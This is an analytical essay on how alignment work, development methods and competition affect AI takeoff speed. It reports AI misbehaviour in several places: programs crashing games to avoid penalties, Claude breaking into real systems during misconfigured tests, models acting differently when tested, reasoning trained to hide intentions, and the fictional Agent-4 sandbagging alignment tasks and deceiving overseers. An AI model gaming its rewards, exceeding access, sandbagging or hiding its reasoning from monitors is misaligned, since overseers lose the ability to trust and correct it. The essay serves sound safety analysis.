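In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to improve itself. Self-improvement is one of the best uses of the AI's resources because it helps with everything the AI does afterwards. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that greater intelligence, like self-preservation and acquiring resources, is a means to most final goals. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that gains little from becoming smarter because it can get reliable expert advice. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also predicts that AIs that can improve themselves will do so, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

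Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Alignment work might counteract such drives if developers can train a model to leave its own design alone, use only the computing power people have given it, or stop when a task is done. This would slow takeoff most in scenarios like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in which an AI spreads to ten thousand times as much hardware without permission, because a model that reliably refuses to take hardware would not make that jump.

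Giving an AI a modest task isn't enough to limit what it does. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) describes an AI told to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check its work repeatedly, because it could always have missed a speck. Training can also teach an AI something other than the limit its designers intended. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers penalized game-playing programs for being killed, and the programs learned to crash the game when they were about to lose.

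Even a perfect limit of this kind would have little effect on speed if people instruct AI to make the improvements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which is that Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Claude can do this work by following instructions, without any desire for a better successor. Removing that desire therefore slows takeoff only to the extent that AI would otherwise have done research that nobody authorized. When the developer wants the research done, the speed stays the same, but people keep the ability to stop it.

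### Requiring proof of safety before the next step

A rule can slow AI development by requiring a safety case before a new model is used to develop its successor. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each generation of AI and another four to complete the safety case. Each cycle then takes ten months instead of six. If better alignment methods shorten the safety case to one month, the cycle falls to seven months. Takeoff is still slower than it would be without the rule, but the better methods remove most of the delay.

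The rule would matter more as AI sped up the rest of the work. If development took only one month and the safety case still took four, each cycle would last five months instead of one, and the safety case would largely determine the speed of takeoff. The rule would also become extremely expensive for the company, giving its managers strong reasons to weaken it or to let AI do the checking, which only makes sense if they already trust the AI.

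Alignment work can also make it possible to require proof that an AI system is safe. If nobody knows how to prove this, the requirement amounts to a ban, which governments may not be willing to pass. Once researchers have a method that works but takes time, lawmakers can reasonably require it. The same research could therefore slow takeoff by making the requirement acceptable and later speed it up by making compliance quick.

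For any of this to happen, the rule has to apply before a company uses the model for its own research, and people have to recognize when a model is capable enough to need the check. The second condition is already hard to meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A blog post on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models now score too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability for the tests to tell them apart.

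The developer must also stop when it cannot meet the standard. One complaint on Calvin's list is that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A flexible policy may well be more sensible for a company that cannot predict how its models will turn out, but nobody can count on it to slow takeoff.

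### Trust lets AI do more of the research

Developers check an AI's work because it may be mistaken and because, if the AI is misaligned, it may be sabotaging them. The more confident they are that a system is aligned, the less they need to check and the more research they can hand over to it, which speeds up takeoff. The effect grows as AI gets faster.

If a research task takes an AI two hours and a person another two hours to check, dropping the check would double the speed. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it finishes its part in 12 minutes, but the whole task still takes 2 hours and 12 minutes. Dropping the check would then make the task eleven times as fast. A company in this position would gain more from a good reason to skip the check than from another large improvement in the AI's speed.

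Better alignment speeds up research only if distrust is keeping the company from delegating work to AI. Often the AI isn't good enough at the task, and then alignment makes no difference. Competition can also push developers to delegate before they have good grounds for trust. Amodei described the heavy use of Claude in Anthropic's own research as ordinary business. If companies will hand over most of the research anyway, better alignment can add little speed, because they will already have accepted the risk and gained most of the speedup.

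Some alignment research reduces developers' trust in their models. A test that catches a model hiding its mistakes gives the developer a reason to keep people checking its work, which slows research down. A training method that only makes a model look aligned will speed up research just as much as one that works, because the speed depends on whether developers believe the model is aligned. It is more dangerous, though, because that belief is wrong.

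### An AI with its own alignment problem

Salib, a law professor, argues that if people have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and does not share their goals, then so does an AI considering building a better one. An AI that cannot align its successor therefore has reason not to build it. Salib uses words like "fear" metaphorically, since the argument requires only that an AI pursuing a goal will act as if it had such reasons.

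Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new system starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, and when the creator tries to switch it off, it destroys the creator. Copying the creator's goal into the new system doesn't necessarily prevent this, because if each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the new system is a stronger competitor.

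The creator could try to prevent this by making both systems optimize exactly the same function, running on the same hardware and stored in the same place. But the creator may not care about that function. Training can produce an AI that pursues something that only correlated with the intended goal during training, much as evolution selected people for having descendants and produced people who care about food and sex. An AI trained to make paper clips might have learned to value collecting steel. Its successor could discover that aluminum clips are cheaper and have no use for steel. To pass on its actual goals, the first AI would have to find them inside its own network, which is one of the main problems that human alignment researchers face.

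The AI's behavior then depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align a more capable system.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognizing risk, alignment | Improves itself until it recognizes the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognizing risk | Improves itself without ever pausing |
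| Recognizing risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognizing risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it has learned to do both |
| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it is able to |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Few of the ways to build a capable AI also make it aligned, so the ability to build an aligned one should come later than the ability to build a capable one. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. Competition between AIs might force them to improve anyway, but Salib thinks they could cooperate more easily than people, for instance by showing each other their code.

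If this is right, solving alignment in advance would remove something that slows takeoff. AIs as well as people could use published methods for aligning a more capable system, which would move the world from the third row of the table to the last. An AI that people had already aligned would improve itself in ways they approve of. But a misaligned AI could use the same methods to make sure that its successor shared its goals, which would make takeoff both faster and more dangerous.

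Many readers of a shorter version of the paper doubted that AIs would be very reluctant to improve themselves. One pointed out that people improve themselves all the time, with medication, practice and better tools, and rarely worry about becoming someone else. An AI could run on faster chips, add memory, attach a search engine, or make copies of itself and delete them after a task. Each safe step would make it better at checking the next one. Salib replied that such changes are less likely to transform what an AI can do, and that even a large increase in speed might change its behavior. But many safe changes could add up, and AI companies already get large gains from running more copies of a model for longer.

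Other readers argued that the first AIs to improve themselves might be those that do not care whether their goals survive, and that an AI with a very simple goal might find it easy to pass on. The most damaging reply, at least for predictions about speed, is that an AI's makers will have it do the research regardless of its preferences. An AI's reluctance to risk its goals would slow takeoff only if it has goals of its own and can either refuse the work or secretly do it badly.

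AI progress has not leveled off since 2024, and models carry out AI research when their developers ask. So far, there is no sign that models are holding back progress in a way that alignment work could change. Either today's models lack the stable goals that Salib's argument assumes, or they have such goals and don't act on them. The argument could still apply to later systems.

### Alignment methods that make AI more useful

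The clearest historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step toward harder alignment problems. Critics later argued that this work made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

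Christiano responded in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He argued that other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and that someone else would soon have developed RLHF.

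One critic thought the effect was far larger. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and models that had been available for much longer, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not yet noticed how good language models had become, though they soon would have anyway. He estimated the effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks, while the critic estimated it at eight to sixteen.

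A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that insulted and threatened some users. The critic took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, so the case doesn't reliably show what RLHF's absence does. The two estimates are also closer than they sound, since even the higher one is under four months. That estimate covers an entire product launch, of which the alignment method was only one part.

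These numbers describe timelines, but releasing RLHF early could still have slowed takeoff, as Christiano also argued. If researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they found out what AI could do. Companies would also have been spending less on each training run, which would have left more room for a sudden increase later. This is the overhang argument applied to an alignment method, in which early release brings AGI a little closer but makes progress toward it smoother.

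An alignment method that every developer has used for years gives no further speedup when takeoff begins. Alignment work is more likely to speed up takeoff itself if it solves a problem that becomes serious only then, such as getting reliable research out of an AI when people can no longer judge the results.

### The least careful developer may set the pace

Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. This makes it hard for one company to slow takeoff by itself. If the leading developer is six months ahead and pauses for a year, the first superintelligence arrives about six months later than it would have without the pause, and a less careful company builds it. The delay could be somewhat longer if the second company had been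 copying the leader, since it would have less to copy.

Competition weakens the effects that slow takeoff more than those that speed it up. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt anything that makes models more useful or lets them do more research without supervision. A method that takes extra time spreads only if a law, an agreement or public pressure makes other companies use it. So even if alignment researchers produced as many methods that save time as methods that take extra time, the ones that save time would spread further.

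Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He gave the example of Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was very unpopular. The law does bind Anthropic's competitors, which a voluntary policy cannot do. But the strategy also requires Anthropic to keep up with the fastest developers (Calvin's list includes a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"), and this limits how much it can slow down by itself.

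Companies would probably accept a longer delay if the danger were more obvious. Christiano once predicted a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his typical scenario for a bad outcome. He expected 5 to 50 percent of AI investment to go to alignment, while the person he was debating expected 1 to 5 percent. If Christiano is right, research that makes a hidden danger visible could slow the industry more than any one company could by holding back.

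### Safety measures may fail without anyone noticing

Developers might adopt a safety measure and wrongly believe that it works. Writing for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

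The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

Limited capability is a poor basis for safety during takeoff, because that is when models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes. It also warns that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Reviews take time as well. METR's assessment of the automated research risks from the models of July 15 came out on November 5, sixteen weeks later and long after a takeoff that was fast by Bostrom's definition would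 have ended.

Anthropic has already had a check fail in this way. An outside partner built some cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, and Claude broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three such incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission only while collecting material to share with METR. A much broader search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. The same Risk Report disclosed that a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

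People made these mistakes, and the models did nothing to hide them. Failures would be harder to find if models behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. METR (2026) warned in March that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

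A measure meant to slow takeoff can speed it up and hide the danger if it fails unnoticed. Developers may skip other precautions because they wrongly believe that training has removed an AI's reason to gain power. Where a rule requires a safety case, a faulty one lets development continue as if the rule did not exist. Developers' trust in an AI speeds up research even when it is mistaken, because trust depends only on what they believe.

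### When advance alignment work changes the speed

Alignment work slows takeoff when it supports a check that developers must complete before a new model helps build the next one. The check has to take significant time and cover every developer close to the frontier. Alignment work also slows takeoff if it stops AIs from improving themselves without permission, or if it reveals a problem serious enough to make companies hold back.

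Alignment work done in advance speeds takeoff when people stay in the research loop mainly because they don't trust AIs, or when it shortens a safety check that would otherwise delay the next model. If AIs someday have their own goals and can refuse to build successors, solving alignment could also remove their reason to refuse.

If companies would hand research over to AI at the same rate with or without alignment work, that work affects only the danger of takeoff, by determining whether the resulting systems do what people intend. The speed depends instead on what the AI can do, how much computing power is available and how hard competitors are pushing. This seems closest to the present situation, in which companies already give their models a large share of AI research based on evidence that outside reviewers find weak. That could change quickly once AI can do nearly all of the research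 and human checking becomes the slowest step, because greater trust in the AI would then speed up research far more than it does today.

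## How the method of building AI could change takeoff speed

AI can improve AI only as fast as the tightest bottleneck allows, whether that is new ideas, chips, the weeks a training run takes, or work that only people can do. The tightest bottleneck depends on how developers build AI, so their choice of method could change takeoff speed even if they don't consider takeoff when making it.

| Route to AGI | What limits the next improvement | Takeoff its supporters or critics expect |
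|---|---|---|
| A program that rewrites its own code | Insight, until the program needs better hardware | Hours to a year |
| Neural networks scaled up in large training runs | Chips and training time | Months to years |
| Many narrow services that take over AI research task by task | Human work on the remaining tasks, then chips | Gradual at first, with no obvious top speed |
| AI modeled on the brain | Insight until the method works; people disagree about what comes next | Under a week to several years |

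### Programs that rewrite themselves

The self-rewriting AI that Yudkowsky imagined needs no new factory and perhaps no long training run between improvements, so its skill at finding them is the main limit on its speed. In the most extreme version, the AI goes from one person's ability to a whole civilization's within days or hours.

One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a blog post that disputes this version, expected software changes alone to make an AI between 10 and 1,000 times better. Further improvement would require new hardware, which is slow and expensive to make. The reader worried most about a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months. That would still be very fast, but people would have months to notice and react.

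### Scaled-up neural networks

Today's language models can't improve themselves just by editing their code, because their abilities are stored in billions of numbers that are set during training. Building a better model usually takes many small experiments, then weeks or months of training on expensive chips.

Better algorithms may depend on those chips more than they seem to. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the innovations the group tested gave small gains, totaling less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. It attributes most of the past decade's progress to a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced was ten times larger at the scale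 of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If companies had switched to it in 2018 and since changed only the size of their models, standard methods would still show another tenfold improvement in algorithms.

If this is right, a company with thousands of excellent AI researchers but no additional chips might progress more slowly than past trends suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as moderate evidence that rules limiting algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit computing power. It adds that the finding could be used to argue for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms alone.

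MIT FutureTech's result covers only pretraining, and changes outside pretraining can also alter the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. The need for chips slows this route but doesn't fully determine its speed, because a new way of training can get much more out of the same chips.

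### Many narrow services

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become superhuman without anyone building a single agent that improves itself. He pictured a large collection of services, each doing a limited task for a client. A translation service might draw on broad knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but only to translate the text it was given.

AI research consists of separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. AI systems can take these over one at a time. Drexler thought automating research this way was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because putting the same skills into one agent that modifies itself would be harder and bring no advantage.

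At first, human work limits the speed of research. If AI instantly does nine out of ten equally long tasks, research goes only ten times as fast, because people still have to do the tenth. Once AI can do that one too, only chips and the length of experiments limit the speed. Progress by this route could therefore look gradual for years and then speed up sharply near the end. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the eventual pace.

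He also thought human oversight need not slow it down. Basic research produces better algorithms and other building blocks, which have no effect on the world until somebody uses them, so people could watch the research from outside without approving each step. Products need human guidance, but customers want that anyway. Separating basic research from products is less reassuring if the AI doing the research might sabotage it, since the faults could end up in every product built on the results.

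Drexler wrote shortly before the first widely noticed language models appeared. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later blog post, points out that he did not discuss foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author had taken him to mean that developers would train a new model for each task. In that case, improving a translation model would not improve a chip design model. With a shared foundation model, one successful training run can improve hundreds of services at once, including those that do AI research, so progress comes in larger steps.

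### AI modeled on the brain

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain, to show how a safety argument can change once people treat takeoff speed as something they can influence. Safety researchers had argued against this approach because such a system would probably be much harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But a system that is hard to understand may also be hard to improve, even for the system itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered a slow takeoff so much better that "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

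A small change in the assumptions can cancel the benefit of this trade, as some invented numbers illustrate. In the earlier example, a fast takeoff has a probability of 40 percent, and the chance of a good outcome is 30 percent if takeoff is fast and 70 percent if it is slow, which gives 54 percent overall. A brain-like design might halve the probability of a fast takeoff to 20 percent, but cut the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff to 10 percent. The overall chance would then rise to 58 percent. However, an AI that nobody understands is also harder to control in a slow takeoff. If this reduces the chance of a good outcome there from 70 to 65 percent, the overall chance falls back to 54 percent.

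The example also assumes that an AI has to understand itself to speed up AI progress. Today's neural networks are very hard to understand, but they still contribute to it by writing code and running experiments, much as human researchers do without knowing how their own brains work.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, instead expects brain-like AI to produce a sudden takeoff, even without any self-improvement. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple learning method used by the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and that one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so building such AI still requires new insight.

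Byrnes expects almost nothing to slow takeoff once someone finds the method. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, perhaps in a couple of weeks. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, and that one training run might reach both within the same week.

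Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the research would come before it could do anything useful. After it reached human level, its makers could add neurons, run it faster or make copies. These steps don't require anyone to understand what the AI has learned, so the difficulty of understanding it would not slow takeoff much.

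If Byrnes is right, people could do little to slow the takeoff. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI, and monitoring the large data centers would help only slightly. The best hope would be for one group to get far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead to run safety tests. Byrnes thinks this could realistically gain months at most.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of the method should come first. More than a year before the method needed only a gaming card, somebody with a huge cluster of chips could use a less efficient version to automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would make the change even more gradual. Greenblatt noted that the core of a language model can be explained in about 30 pages, yet progress took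 many years. He estimated from systems related to AlphaZero that going from a skilled human level at Go to far above the best players takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

Another reader added that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's method must have useful partial versions. A third reader replied that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

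Byrnes doubted that mixing in imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would only get in the way of learning. He loosely compared language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this comparison, language models would already do a large share of human work before the new method arrived, so the new method would not appear in a world like today's.

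In his 2026 post, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have made training language models less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. He suggests that better learning algorithms account for only a factor of five in that 600-fold saving, and that better data, cheaper hardware and tuning account for the rest. If developers get close to the best version of a method this quickly, a new method might not need years of refinement either. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says that he has no experience of training language models.

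Byrnes's prediction about language models has held up worse. He expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. But they now do a good deal of AI research. They may reach superintelligence before anyone understands the cortex, or they may discover the brain's method themselves. In the second case, most of his argument would still hold, because it depends on what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

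### Readable and hidden reasoning

Developers of language models also choose how their models reason. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which people or other AIs can read. A model could instead pass its internal state directly from one step to the next as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model that reasons in text to a person with no short-term memory, who has to keep writing thoughts down and rereading them. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it can choose among 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much information as a single number inside the network. Passing on the network's internal vectors, which contain thousands of numbers, could carry over 1,000 times as much information.

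A model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of written sentences might do better research, which would speed up takeoff, but people would lose their easiest way of noticing a bad plan. Training such a model is also slower. When a model learns from a written sentence, it can practice predicting every word at the same time, because the earlier words are already known. With hidden vectors, it must finish each step before starting the next. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that used the method in its best models. They expected it to become worthwhile as techniques improved and companies spent more on the later stages of training, where the slowdown matters less.

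Written reasoning is useful for safety only if it shows what the model is really doing. If developers reward thoughts that look good, a model may learn to hide its intentions behind harmless-looking text. Keeping reasoning readable therefore also means giving up some ways of training it.

If only one company accepts a slower or weaker method, it may fall behind its competitors. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting the total risk each company may create, for example to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies would then have a reason to agree on AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because the change would help all of them stay under the limit. The proposal needs assessors who can estimate such risks well, and Lifland and colleagues admit that it leaves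 room for government incompetence or malice.

How long a safer but less efficient method would delay a company depends heavily on when the company adopts it. If efficiency normally triples each year, a tenfold loss sets the company back about two years. But if AI has already made research 20 times as fast, the company could make up the loss in under six weeks. To slow takeoff for longer, the safer method would also have to make the AI worse at research, or stay less efficient no matter how much work went into improving it.

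### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The story in *AI 2027* has two endings, which differ because of a decision about hidden reasoning. In March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, gives its AI the ability to reason in this hidden way and automates coding. By September its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and neither people nor older models can follow its thoughts. Staff then notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

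In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, and the copies start to contradict one another when questioned. Once staff have proof that Agent-4 was deceiving them, they shut it down and train Safer-1, which has to reason in English.

Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. They can also see how each change in training affects those goals, which lets them build an aligned successor, Safer-2, by January 2028. OpenBrain then returns to a more powerful design. People can't read the thoughts of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, and research is soon 200 times as fast.

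Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, compared with December 2027 in the other ending. Takeoff, measured from the automation of coding, lasts 13 months instead of nine. Giving up more than two-thirds of the AI's research speed delays superintelligence by only four months because the loss is temporary. In the story, the main benefit of the slower research is that people learn how to train the next model.

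Training a weaker model with readable reasoning uses up OpenBrain's entire lead. It regains the lead only because the US government shuts down five other companies' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. Without that intervention, the switch to readable reasoning might have let a less careful developer take the lead.

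MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the other ending the only realistic one and criticizes the slowdown for involving "wildly optimistic miracles". The slowdown does need a lot of luck, since Agent-4 has to be caught while people can still shut it down, and researchers have to solve much of alignment in about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the slowdown as the most likely way for people to stay in control from that point, and that they don't recommend it as a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a later proposal for an international agreement, in which Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

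### Starting early or holding back

Developers can also affect takeoff speed by choosing when to build and release each system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that the safest course is an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. The argument for starting early is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. If takeoff were still slow after a late AGI, that would be safer still, because people would have more time both before and during takeoff.

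The method of building AI could change takeoff speed mainly through overhang, a stock of chips that builds up before AI developers use it. If the supply of AI chips doubles every year, developers who begin with barely enough for a useful system have to wait for more chips before each improvement, so people see AI get better step by step. If developers begin ten years later, they have about 1,000 times as many chips. Their first useful system could quickly become much larger, or run as 1,000 times as many copies. A ban on large training runs could have a similar effect if companies kept buying chips during the ban.

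Altman also thought developers could coordinate more easily in an early takeoff. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, most of them accepted that AI could be dangerous, and they needed data centers too large to hide. Later there might be more companies, and they might have less in common.

The last part of the argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. Researchers can run safety experiments on powerful AI only once it exists, governments often write rules in response to what they can already see, and people learn to deal with a technology by using it. These are also reasons to release AI in small steps, so that each system is only a little more capable than the last and developers can use the older one to help check the newer one.

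One objection is that early release speeds up AI research, because programmers and scientists use each new model to build the next. This shortens the total time before superintelligence. One critic guessed that pausing for six months now would make takeoff about three months shorter, because there would be more unused capacity when work resumed. On that guess, refusing to pause makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth at least twice as much as a month today, not merely more. It may well be worth that much.

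Early release also brings in money for more chips. Using existing chips reduces an overhang only if the supply doesn't grow in response. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and in January 2025 it and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. If language models keep improving steadily, companies will use most of those chips as they arrive, and the early spending can make takeoff smoother. But if somebody discovers a much more efficient method, such as the one Byrnes expects, a huge stock of chips will be ready for it, which can make takeoff more sudden.

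Governments could also reduce a hardware overhang by limiting chip production, which depends on a few companies in a few countries. AI development could then start later without a large stock of unused hardware.

The prospects for coordination have also worsened since 2023. Chinese companies now build strong models that trail those of the American leaders by some months, and the American leaders are competing harder with each other. Altman's argument was partly about acting before coordination became harder.

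Not every method of building AI lets developers release it in small steps. The weaker early versions Greenblatt describes would give them something to release along the way. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI does almost nothing useful until it is nearly superintelligent, people would have no series of modest products to get used to.

### Strong models that stay inside the company

Even when AI improves steadily, outsiders may see a sudden jump if a company keeps its best models to itself, and the same delay causes a bigger jump when AI speeds up research more. Suppose a company waits three months before announcing each new model. If AI makes its research go 1.5 times as fast, the public is about four and a half months of ordinary progress behind. If AI makes its research go 50 times as fast, the public is more than 12 years of ordinary progress behind.

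In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 because it is dangerous, and uses it for AI research instead. Only a few staff and officials, along with Chinese spies, know what it can do. Employees inside the company see every step of the progress that follows, but the public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when somebody leaks an internal memo to a newspaper. America's allies are furious to learn that the models they had seen were obsolete.

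Secrecy also makes world output a worse warning sign, since an AI that only does research inside its company adds little to output until the company starts selling what the AI can do.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might never reach the stage of internal use. It would need so few chips that its developers wouldn't have to earn money from early versions to buy more chips, and engineers could achieve more by improving it than by preparing it for customers. Superintelligence might then arrive while the developers were still testing.

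A company often has good safety reasons not to release a powerful model, since criminals could misuse it. But it could still publish the model's test results and say how much the model speeds up the company's research, so that outsiders could follow the rise in capabilities without access to the model.

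## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

As AI takes over AI research, better AI can do more of the research, but each further improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Economists and forecasters have built models to work out which effect is stronger. These models can also show whether a safety measure would only prolong a takeoff or would stop it from accelerating.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

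Tom Davidson's 2023 model treats the step from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks as a distance that developers cover at a certain speed. The distance is an increase in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on training

If better algorithms let developers get the same result with half the computation, software quality has doubled. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

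Open Philanthropy's summary estimates the time in three steps. If AI did none of the work, rising investment and human research would increase effective compute about threefold a year and cover the distance in eight years. Modeling the limits on investment and research more carefully lengthens this to 12 years. Letting AI take over part of the work then shortens it to five.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models the feedback with three equations, for hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services. When effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in all three areas. Effective compute then rises further because hardware research makes computation cheaper, software research produces better algorithms, and a richer economy has more money for training.

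Tasks that AI can't do yet hold back the rest. Davidson represented this with a number borrowed from economic studies of how well machines replace workers. In a simplified version with the same value, and with the same number of people on each remaining task, the most that unlimited AI labor can speed up research is

maximum speedup = 1 / (share of tasks left to people)²

If AI does half of the tasks, research goes at most four times as fast. If AI does 90 percent, research can go up to 100 times as fast. As with Drexler's services, most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last tasks.

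Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. Takeoff tended to be faster when AGI was easier to build, partly because developers would then start with a small share of the world's AI chips and could quickly use more of them. Davidson also guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year.

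Some of these inputs are out of date. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034, but they have already done so. The model's median date for AGI was 2043. It also left out shortages of training data and the delay between building an AI and putting it to use.

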